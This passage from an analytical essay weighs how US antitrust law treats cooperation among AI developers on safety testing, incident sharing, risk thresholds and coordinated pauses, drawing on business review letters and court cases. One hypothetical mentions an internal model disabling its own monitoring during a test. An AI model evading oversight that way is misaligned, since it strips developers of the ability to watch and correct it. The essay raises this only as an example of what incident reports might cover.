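| Separate staff | Testers do no work on pricing, sales or release plans, and stay out of it for six months afterward | Advice in the 2000 Guidelines to keep marketing staff out of joint research |
| No commercial data | Testers promise not to discuss prices, costs, customers, computing capacity or release dates | EPRI and CyberPoint |
| Outside intermediary | The testing body controls access to the models and checks every report | Flexi-Van and Direct ChassisLink |
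| Open membership | Any developer that meets published technical standards can join on equal terms and leave at any time | EPRI and CyberPoint |
| Independent decisions | No developer promises to delay, change or withhold a model | EPRI |

These safeguards would work less well for AI models than for computer viruses. If Alder always submitted a model a month before its release, Birch would learn the release date from the submission. The fixed windows don't remove this problem, but they reduce it, because a developer might submit a model weeks or months before release, or one that it never releases.

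Anonymity also offers little protection when only three companies take part. If Cedar receives an anonymous report it didn't write, the report must have come from Alder or Birch. With all six developers in the program, it could have come from any of five, although the technical details might still reveal which one. Open membership therefore makes the exchange safer in this respect, but it leaves fewer independent rivals outside the program.

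The hardest problem is that dangerous abilities overlap with valuable ones. A model that is unusually good at breaking into computers is probably also good at programming, which customers pay for. Birch's testers could therefore learn from a safety test how strong Alder's next product will be, whereas a virus signature reveals nothing comparable about the company that shares it. The testing body could keep exact scores from the testers, but they would still remember what the model did.

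The Division might decline to take a position, as it did in 2013 with Intellectual Property Exchange International, which planned a financial exchange for patent licenses. The Division saw possible benefits and adequate safeguards against sharing sensitive information. But the plan was novel, and the Division could not tell whether the exchange would avoid offering licenses that competed with one another. Alder, Birch and Cedar could get the same answer if the Division could not tell how much their testers would learn. A one-year trial with a single kind of test would reduce that uncertainty.

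### How the odds change with the plan

The table gives rough odds for this plan and several variations, assuming that the developers offer all applicable safeguards. The odds are inferences from past letters and court decisions, and neither agency has endorsed them. Another careful reader could easily put the middle ones 20 points higher or lower.

| Plan | What each developer gives up | Rough chance of a favorable letter |
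|---|---|---|
| Test released models again | Almost nothing | 95% |
| Share incident reports | Secrecy about its failures | 90% |
| Write common tests that anyone may use | Some influence over how others judge its models | 80% |
| Test unreleased models | Some secrecy about its next product | 65% |
| Recommend a common risk threshold | Nothing binding, but it may feel pressure to comply | 55% |
| Agree to obey a common risk threshold | The freedom to sell some models | 15% |
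| Agree to a coordinated pause | The freedom to develop or release new models | Under 5% |

**Sharing incidents.** This plan most closely resembles EPRI's and CyberPoint's. The developers would exchange descriptions of what went wrong and how to prevent it, and each would decide what to do with the information. The main risk is in reporting incidents that involve unreleased models. If one of Alder's internal models disabled its own monitoring during a test, Alder could report how the model did it and how to prevent it, but leave out the model's name, size and what Alder was training it to do. A report on a failure in a product already on sale would need less editing.

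**Common tests.** Once developers agree on tests, the tests start to influence how customers and governments judge every model, including those of competitors that had no say, so fair procedure matters more. When the Division approved the IEEE's patent policy in 2015, it noted that the committee responsible for the policy had considered 680 public comments and that several bodies within the organization had approved the result. It also noted that patent owners who refused to make the licensing promise could still take part in the IEEE's work. EPRI had told the Division that its exchanges might lead to common security specifications for future equipment, which it would make available to all affected manufacturers, and Klein did not object.

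This variation may soon be real. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They could improve their chances under review by letting smaller developers vote, publishing drafts for comment and leaving everyone free to use other tests. One expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question about AI safety cooperation warned of a long history, also known to the Division's lawyers, of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

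**Common risk thresholds.** A threshold sets the test score above which a model is considered too dangerous. Suppose the developers score models from 0 to 100 on how much they help with designing a virus, and Alder's next model scores 62, Birch's 55 and Cedar's 40. If the three only recommend a threshold of 60, Alder can still release its model and explain why. If they promise to obey it, Alder must hold its model back, and Birch and Cedar gain customers without improving their own models. A binding threshold of 50 would stop Birch too, so in choosing the number, the developers would in effect be negotiating over whose products may reach the market.

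The best precedent for a recommended threshold is a 2013 letter to the Greater New York Hospital Association, which represented 250 hospitals and care facilities. The association wanted to measure doctors against a common benchmark so that hospitals could pay them bonuses for better and more efficient care. The Division approved, partly because each hospital would decide for itself whether to take part and how much to pay. A recommended threshold could likewise let each developer decide whether to adopt it. But if all three developers announced that they would follow it, a plaintiff could argue that the recommendation was really a binding agreement.

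An agreement to obey the threshold has no such precedent. EPRI's participants each decided how much risk to accept, but a binding threshold would prevent developers from making that decision individually. The developers would have to show that the agreement benefits competition enough to justify keeping products from customers. The Division would more likely decline to state its intentions than approve the agreement.

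**A coordinated pause** adds to the proposal a promise to stop work or hold back products, which the Division would see as a plain limit on output. As Felstead notes, the Supreme Court wrote in a 1984 case about college football broadcasts that such limits between competitors are ordinarily illegal per se. The NCRPA excludes most such agreements from its protection, and the pandemic letters would support a pause only if a federal agency directed it.

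The request would also be awkward to write, because the triggers and checks that make a pause credible also make it obvious that the agreement limits output. The Division could still decline to sue, but it would be telling the public that it did not plan to enforce the law against an agreement that courts would probably find illegal. Its decision would not prevent subscribers from suing.

OpenAI's charter contains a different kind of promise to stop, which Felstead calls the "Assist Clause". The company commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement. To assist a competitor, it would presumably need the competitor's consent, and the two would then have an agreement under which one of them leaves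 the market. The clause does not identify a partner or define when a project qualifies, so OpenAI would have to wait for a specific deal before it could get useful comfort.

### What the Supreme Court told the engineers

The National Society of Professional Engineers did not let its members discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare engineers by price. The society defended this ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect quality and safety.

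In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a judge applying the rule of reason asks whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for the public. Congress answered the second question when it passed the Sherman Act, so the Court did not need to decide whether bidding was dangerous. Congress can exempt an industry that is too dangerous for ordinary competition, but the companies in that industry can't exempt themselves.

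The case for a coordinated pause is often very close to the engineers' argument. Developers say they are in a race that tempts them to release models before they understand them, and that they would be more careful if they could all slow down together. They may well be right, and AI could do far more damage than a badly designed bridge. But the Court rejected this kind of argument, and it remains the same kind of argument when the danger is greater.

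The decision probably also limits what the agencies can accept. Another expert who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's question thought that the decision arguably bars the agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and that they lack the expertise to do so anyway. The expert feared that if the agencies considered safety, other industries would ask them to consider other social goals.

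But the Court left room for some safety arguments. It accepted that professional rules can sometimes promote competition, and in a footnote it recognized that lower courts had upheld marketing restrictions related to product safety when the restrictions had no anticompetitive effect. Incident sharing and joint tests can fit within these limits, because developers can defend them without claiming that competition is dangerous.

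### Safety as quality, and as a condition for the market

AI developers could reply that safety is part of product quality. Companies compete on quality as well as price, so an agreement that leads to better products can help competition. The Division accepted a modest version of this argument when it counted better security as a benefit in the CyberPoint letter. Customers clearly care about some kinds of AI safety. A hospital would pay more for a model that does not leak patient records, and if joint testing helps all three developers fix such leaks, the hospital gets a better choice of products.

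The engineers also said they were protecting quality, but they lost. Joint tests differ from the engineers' ban on bidding in how they affect customers' choices. The ban kept prices from clients so that they would not choose a cheap engineer. Joint tests give developers information they can use to improve their products, and if the developers publish the results, customers can compare models more easily. A pause is closer to the ban, since it keeps customers from buying a model that some of them would want.

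The quality argument also leaves out much of the danger. A subscriber who uses a model to write emails gains little from a safeguard that stops a stranger from making a weapon with it. The people it protects may never buy anything from the developer, so a judge who looks only at competition in the market for AI models may be unable to count their safety as a benefit. Developers could answer that business customers want to avoid the scandal and lawsuits that would follow a disaster. Those customers would then be paying for some of the public's safety, but probably only a small part of it.

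Developers can also argue that markets sometimes need cooperation to work. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule because college football teams have to agree on the rules of the game to have any games to sell. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court considered a dentists' group that restricted its members' advertising. Patients have trouble judging dentists' claims, so the Court thought some restrictions might help competition and told the lower court to look more closely before condemning them.

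AI customers have a similar problem. A company that buys a model can't easily check whether it is safe, so a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one. The careful developer then has less reason to spend money on safety. A common test with published results would let the careful developer prove its claim. This is the best competition argument for common tests, and it also supports requiring participants to publish their scores. It gives some support to a recommended threshold, which would help customers understand what a score means.

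The football case offers much less support for a pause. The colleges won the argument over which test applied but still lost, because their plan limited how many games could appear on television. AI developers would have to show that the market can't work unless they pause, even though they already sell models in it. They could argue that one catastrophe would destroy public trust and close the market for everyone. Without evidence of a specific and imminent danger, a court would probably call that speculation.

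Alder, Birch and Cedar would have their strongest case if they tied a short delay to joint repair work. Suppose they discover that all their new models have the same flaw, which lets a stranger take control of a customer's computer. They work on a fix together and agree to hold the models back for the two weeks it takes. They could argue that the fix makes a better product and that the delay is necessary to produce it. The Division would still ask why each company could not take the finished fix and choose its own release date. If their only answer is that one of them might release first, they are again arguing that competition is unsafe.

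## Whether AI firms will ask, and whether the agencies will answer

AI developers have been able to request a business review letter again since July 2026, when the Antitrust Division revived the program after five years. None appears to have done so. Some sought an exemption instead, and officials reacted with suspicion. A letter is a much smaller request, and nothing the officials said rules one out, but the developers have good reasons to hesitate. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that developers or an industry body will make a public request about incident reports or common tests by the end of 2027. A request about a coordinated pause is very unlikely.

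### The revival of July 2026

The business review program had been inactive since the start of the Biden administration. On July 8, 2026, Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general in the Division, announced its return at a Hudson Institute forum on intellectual property. According to Morrison Foerster, she gave companies an "open invitation" to ask about planned conduct. As a lawyer at Ericsson, Kallay had defended the 2020 supplement to the IEEE letter, so she knows how much the Division can change a letter after issuing it.

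Kallay's invitation was apparently not part of her prepared speech, *The Innovation Dance*, which was mainly about patents and did not mention business review letters. Its one reference to AI concerned copyright. She invited companies in general, and there is no sign that she had AI safety in mind.

As of early December 2026, the Division does not appear to have issued a new favorable letter. This is weak evidence of low demand, because at the program's old pace of three to six months, a company that filed on the day of the announcement would get its answer between early October and early January. The Division also keeps a request private until it acts on it, so an AI developer could be waiting for an answer now.

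The program's most visible result so far came on August 5, four weeks after Kallay's announcement, when the Justice Department withdrew its 1987 letter to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which advises on shareholder votes. ISS had told the Division in 1987 that it would advise only on voting and would not discuss its clients' business operations. It later began selling consulting to companies as well, which the Division said directly conflicted with the letter, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026). ISS and one competitor now control more than 90 percent of the market.

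ISS had also become a political target. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order against "politically-motivated proxy advisors" that told several federal agencies to investigate them. The change in ISS's business might have been enough to justify the withdrawal, but the Division let the letter stand for 39 years and acted eight months after the order. AI developers change their products much faster than ISS did, and politicians already argue about them. A developer should expect a letter to last only as long as its program matches the letter's description and the administration has no strong reason to attack it.

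### The waiver exchange of September 2026

In the second week of September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an intentional slowdown of AI development. He said that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. According to Stan, Amodei wrote in an essay that government mediation would help and that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google.

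OpenAI still wanted Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could violate antitrust law, according to *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, September 14, 2026). The two positions are compatible if OpenAI thinks its current work is legally safe but a slowdown might not be.

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave the first official reply on September 15. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Ferguson argued that regulation would create barriers to entry and protect the leading companies from challengers, and that an exemption would then let those companies coordinate. He did not name Anthropic, said he was giving his personal opinion, and noted that President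 Trump would set the government's AI policy.

Later that month, a second official was more open. This top US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

By October the administration's tone had hardened. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" means building defenses against competitors. Amodei had publicly asked for something narrow, so either the companies asked for more in private or the two sides describe the same request differently.

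### What the exchange means for a letter

The Division could give Amodei part of what he wants without Congress. Anthropic could describe the safety conversations it has in mind, including who would take part, which topics they would avoid and whether a lawyer would attend, and ask whether the Division would challenge them. If Anthropic mainly fears a government challenge, a favorable letter would give it most of the protection of a waiver. But since the *Buist* suit, it probably has more to fear from lawsuits by its own subscribers, and only Congress can remove that risk.

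Altman's position does not fit the review procedure well. A company that won't wait for legislation may not want to wait half a year for a letter either. The Division also reviews only conduct that has not begun, so OpenAI can't ask about cooperation it has already started. OpenAI's choice to go to Congress is easier to understand, because a statute could bind every plaintiff, and OpenAI can lobby for one without giving its business plans to a prosecutor.

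Ferguson's objection is weaker against a letter than against an exemption, because a letter leaves antitrust law in force and creates no barrier to entry. But the plan under review could create one. Suppose the six hypothetical developers agreed on common safety tests that cost $5 million per model. Alder, with 35 percent of sales, would barely notice the cost, while Fir, with 5 percent, might release fewer models to avoid it. If customers came to insist on the tests, they would become the kind of barrier Ferguson objects to. The developers could address his objection by splitting the cost in proportion to sales, or by letting small companies run a cheaper version.

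The official who wanted to hear more gave the developers their best opening. Through a business review request, they could formally describe a collaboration to enforcers and provide supporting documents. They would have to start with a modest request, though. After the "moat-digging" remark, an administration that reads every proposal as a step toward a slowdown would probably be more receptive to a request about incident reports than to one that mentioned pacing at all.

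The president's role is harder to judge. The head of the Division signs the letters, but would be unlikely to clear an agreement that the White House had publicly opposed. If the White House decided that joint testing helped American companies against China, the Division would find it much easier to clear it.

### Why a developer might ask

The clearest reason for a developer to request a letter is that a favorable one gives its lawyers grounds to change their advice if they have advised against a project. The letter would also be evidence of good faith in a later suit. It would give the developer some influence over how the Division thinks about AI, since officials tend to use their first letter on a subject as the starting point for the next.

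The Division's current leadership may also be unusually willing to listen. Omeed Assefi, its acting head, said in April 2026 that he was open to "creative solutions" and that officials shouldn't be afraid of "nuanced new approaches to a new problem", according to Semafor. Morrison Foerster sees the program's revival as part of a more practical, business-friendly approach to enforcement. A developer that expects a stricter administration after the next election has some reason to request a letter now, as companies may have done in 2020.

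### Why a developer might not ask

Most companies would worry first about disclosure. In the same interview, Assefi declined to comment on how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together against model copying, but said that the Division monitors such things. Companies that made a request about safety tests would give his staff contracts and business plans, and the staff could ask follow-up questions. The three companies could not easily describe a new project without explaining their existing ones.

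The *Buist* complaint makes publicity riskier. The plaintiffs cite the companies' questions about legality and treat the decision to go ahead anyway as proof of intent. A developer that asked for a letter and waited for the answer would give future plaintiffs only its questions to cite. If it started before the answer came, they could also cite that decision as proof of intent.

Delay is a serious problem for AI firms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their safety standards body by early 2027. If they filed a complete request on December 7, 2026, an answer at the old pace would arrive between March and June 2027. They would have to postpone the launch or leave the first months of work out of the request. Morrison Foerster expects staff shortages to slow the Division's answers, so the wait could easily be longer.

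Congress has given the Division some financial relief. MLex's *US DOJ Antitrust Division can retain merger filing fees over $245m* reports that a spending law let the Division keep any merger filing fees above $245 million in fiscal year 2026. But that fiscal year ended on September 30, and even with extra money, the Division would need time to find or train lawyers who understand how developers test models.

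The Division's leadership has also been unstable. Assefi replaced Gail Slater, who left after less than a year. Semafor reported that she lost the job after lobbyists bypassed her staff and pressed her to drop a monopoly case against Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. President Trump has since nominated Adam Candeub to head the Division. Charles Sauer, a commentator who admires Assefi's light touch, worries that Candeub would use antitrust law more aggressively for conservative goals. Developers could therefore negotiate a plan with one head of the Division and receive their answer from another.

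A letter from the Division may also give firms less comfort while people doubt the Division's independence. In April 2026, congressional Democrats asked for an independent investigation into possible corruption in the Justice Department's antitrust work, citing meetings between its leaders and corporate lobbyists, according to MLex (2026). The allegations concern other cases, but if AI executives met the attorney general shortly before a favorable letter appeared, critics would call the letter a favor, and a later administration would have an excuse to withdraw it. State enforcers might also ignore it. After the Division settled with Live Nation, a group of states continued with their own case and won a jury verdict.

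The worst outcome for a developer is an unfavorable answer. Without a letter, it can say that its lawyers considered the plan lawful, but after a published refusal it would have to explain why it disagreed with the government, and plaintiffs would quote the refusal at the start of their complaints. The developer could avoid this by withdrawing its request in time.

### Why everyone might wait for someone else

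Even if a letter would benefit the whole industry, each developer may prefer that a competitor request it. The Division publishes its reasoning, so a company that did not join the request can still learn from the answer.

Suppose a request costs $2 million in lawyers' fees and staff time. The letter is worth $1.5 million to each of the six hypothetical developers that joins the request, and $1 million to each that only reads the letter.

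| Developers that join | Cost to each | Net gain to each | Gain to a developer that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | −$0.5 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| 3 | $0.67 million | $0.83 million | $1 million |
| 6 | $0.33 million | $1.17 million | None stays out |

No developer would ask alone. If Alder, Birch and Cedar asked together, each would gain, but any of them would gain more by leaving the request to the other two. With all six developers in the group, none would gain by leaving, because leaving would save a developer $0.33 million but lose it $0.5 million in value.

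The figures are invented, but they show why an industry body is more likely than any single developer to make the first request. The Frontier Model Forum already collects money from its members and could split the cost among them. It could also keep the request general enough that no member had to reveal much about its own models.

### Why the agencies might answer, or decline

The Division has invited requests and needs successful ones to show that the program works. An AI request would also give it information it could otherwise get only through an investigation, and a chance to ask for changes before a plan starts. If the Division thinks an exemption is a bad idea, a few careful letters would weaken the case for one in Congress, because they would be evidence that developers can cooperate under existing law. With a letter, the Division could also keep watching conduct that an exemption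 would put outside its authority.

On the other side, a mistake could embarrass the Division. If it cleared a testing program that the developers later used to coordinate releases, its critics would blame the letter. The developers might also advertise the letter as government approval of their safety work, which the Division lacks the expertise to give. And because the Division has few staff, reviewing model tests would take lawyers away from mergers and cartels.

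The Division might also prefer to wait for the court to rule in *Buist*. A favorable letter on a plan close to the alleged agreement would look like an attempt to help the defendants, and a negative one would help the plaintiffs. This is a good reason to refuse a request about pacing, but a much weaker reason to refuse one about incident reports, which need not come up in the plaintiffs' case.

Kallay's objection to a comfort letter in another industry is a further reason for caution. The European Commission had given the letter to a group of carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licenses jointly. ip fray's *U.S. deputy antitrust chief* (2026) reports that she called it "concerning and unusual" in October 2025, and that the Justice Department was investigating the group's members by March 2026. Her objection may have had more to do with patents than with comfort letters, since she has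 long defended the interests of patent owners. But the episode shows that Kallay, who invited requests, does not welcome every joint project, and that comfort from a foreign regulator would not stop the Division from investigating.

The FTC is less likely to answer. Its chairman has said he distrusts the companies' motives, and a Commission opinion needs a majority vote. The agency is also investigating leading AI firms, according to *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* (Bolt, 2026). Its staff could still issue an opinion on a narrow technical exchange, particularly one proposed by smaller developers outside the investigation. For Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, the Division is the only realistic choice for now.

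### What the experts want

The best evidence that antitrust specialists would welcome letters is a survey the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published on November 17, 2026. The Chamber asked its panel whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Most panelists opposed an exemption and saw value in guidance.

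Two of the seven answers that the Chamber quotes mention letters by name. One panelist suggested that the agencies give "prompt (!)" responses to requests, to offer comfort and set limits. Another thought a letter well suited to the issue but wished for more confidence "that today's antitrust agencies would perform better". Both panelists like the procedure but doubt that the agencies will run it well.

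Others disagreed about whether letters would be enough. One wanted regulation in advance because the major developers had shown they lack the right incentives. Another thought a standards body could deal with safety under current law. A third said any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope. The survey is small. The Chamber chose the panel, quotes its members anonymously and does not say how many replied. It also asked about slowing down, which is the hardest kind of cooperation to defend, so the panelists might be less worried about joint tests.

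Felstead considers a business review a useful but "more onerous" alternative to new guidelines. This seems right for a single developer, which would have to submit its own documents to get the comfort that guidelines would give everyone. In March 2026, Felstead suggested that the Justice Department could encourage AI developers to request reviews if it considers their cooperation desirable. Four months later, Kallay told companies that they could request reviews but gave AI developers no sign that the Division wanted them to.

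Hanley and Rao call the exemption bid a ruse, arguing that companies want an exemption so they can limit competition. They propose a way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Whether companies request a letter is a partial test of their view. A letter would be useful to a company that wants to compare safety results but almost useless to one that wants to divide up the market, because the second company could not describe its plan honestly. The longer the developers lobby for an exemption without requesting a letter, the more plausible the suspicion becomes. But their failure to request one so far proves little, because an honest company might also stay away to avoid the disclosure and the lawsuit.

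If Miller is right that existing routes already leave room for safety work, the lack of requests may simply mean that few developers have needed a letter. A developer that only wants to repeat a test of public models can rely on its lawyers and perhaps a notice under the NCRPA. It would need a letter only for something riskier, such as access to unreleased models, which few may have tried to arrange yet.

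### How to make the procedure faster

The Division already has a model for a deadline. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Antitrust Division Institutionalizes Quick Escalation to Front Office* describes the "targeted review" for large mergers that the Division announced on July 23, 2026. The merging companies can agree to answer a set of priority questions first, and they then get a meeting with the Division's leaders within 21 days. Within 14 days of that meeting, the Division makes a decision, such as closing the investigation or changing the list of documents it wants.

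The same timetable would suit a review of joint tests. If Alder, Birch and Cedar submitted their contract, a sample report and their answers to the priority questions on March 1, 2027, they would meet the Division's leaders by March 22 and have an answer by April 5. That is slower than the one-week target the Division announced during the pandemic in 2020, but it would give staff time to learn how the tests work. The Division could again announce a target without changing its rule.

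A deadline would be harder to enforce here than in merger cases. Merging companies can eventually close their deal unless the Division sues, so the Division has a reason to keep to the schedule. A developer waiting for a letter has no such leverage. Treating silence as approval after the deadline would be one solution, but an understaffed Division might then clear plans that nobody had read, and judges would give such approvals little weight. The Division would do better to publish how many requests are pending and how long each has waited, without naming the requesters. A strict deadline could also backfire if staff met it by declining to take a position on anything new.

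A standing fast track for AI safety would do more. The Division could take up to 35 days to review a program for the first time, and seven days when an approved program added a member or a new type of test. The shorter deadline matters because a letter does not cover firms that join later, and developers release new models often. The quick answer to AmerisourceBergen in 2020 is a precedent.

The Division would need to limit what could go through the fast track, or companies would soon call every joint project a safety project. It could accept plans to share incident reports, test models or write voluntary standards, and exclude any plan that restricts prices, releases or research. A coordinated pause would then go through the ordinary procedure, where the Division would have time to consider it but would probably still not approve it. The track would also need a few permanent staff who know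 the subject, because the Division couldn't deliver the promised speed without them.

To protect firms when its leadership changes, which faster review would not do, the Justice Department could copy the FTC's promise not to pursue past conduct that relied on a Commission opinion in good faith. A new head of the Antitrust Division could still end a testing program, but could not sue over tests already completed. Given the Department's record, the promise would change little in criminal cases but would matter more in civil ones.

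None of these changes would make a request private or stop a subscriber from suing, so they would probably persuade only developers that were already close to asking. Felstead proposed the easiest first step. The Division could publicly invite the Frontier Model Forum to submit a plan for sharing incident reports, and promise to answer it by a certain date. If the developers declined, Ferguson and other skeptics would have better evidence for their suspicions.
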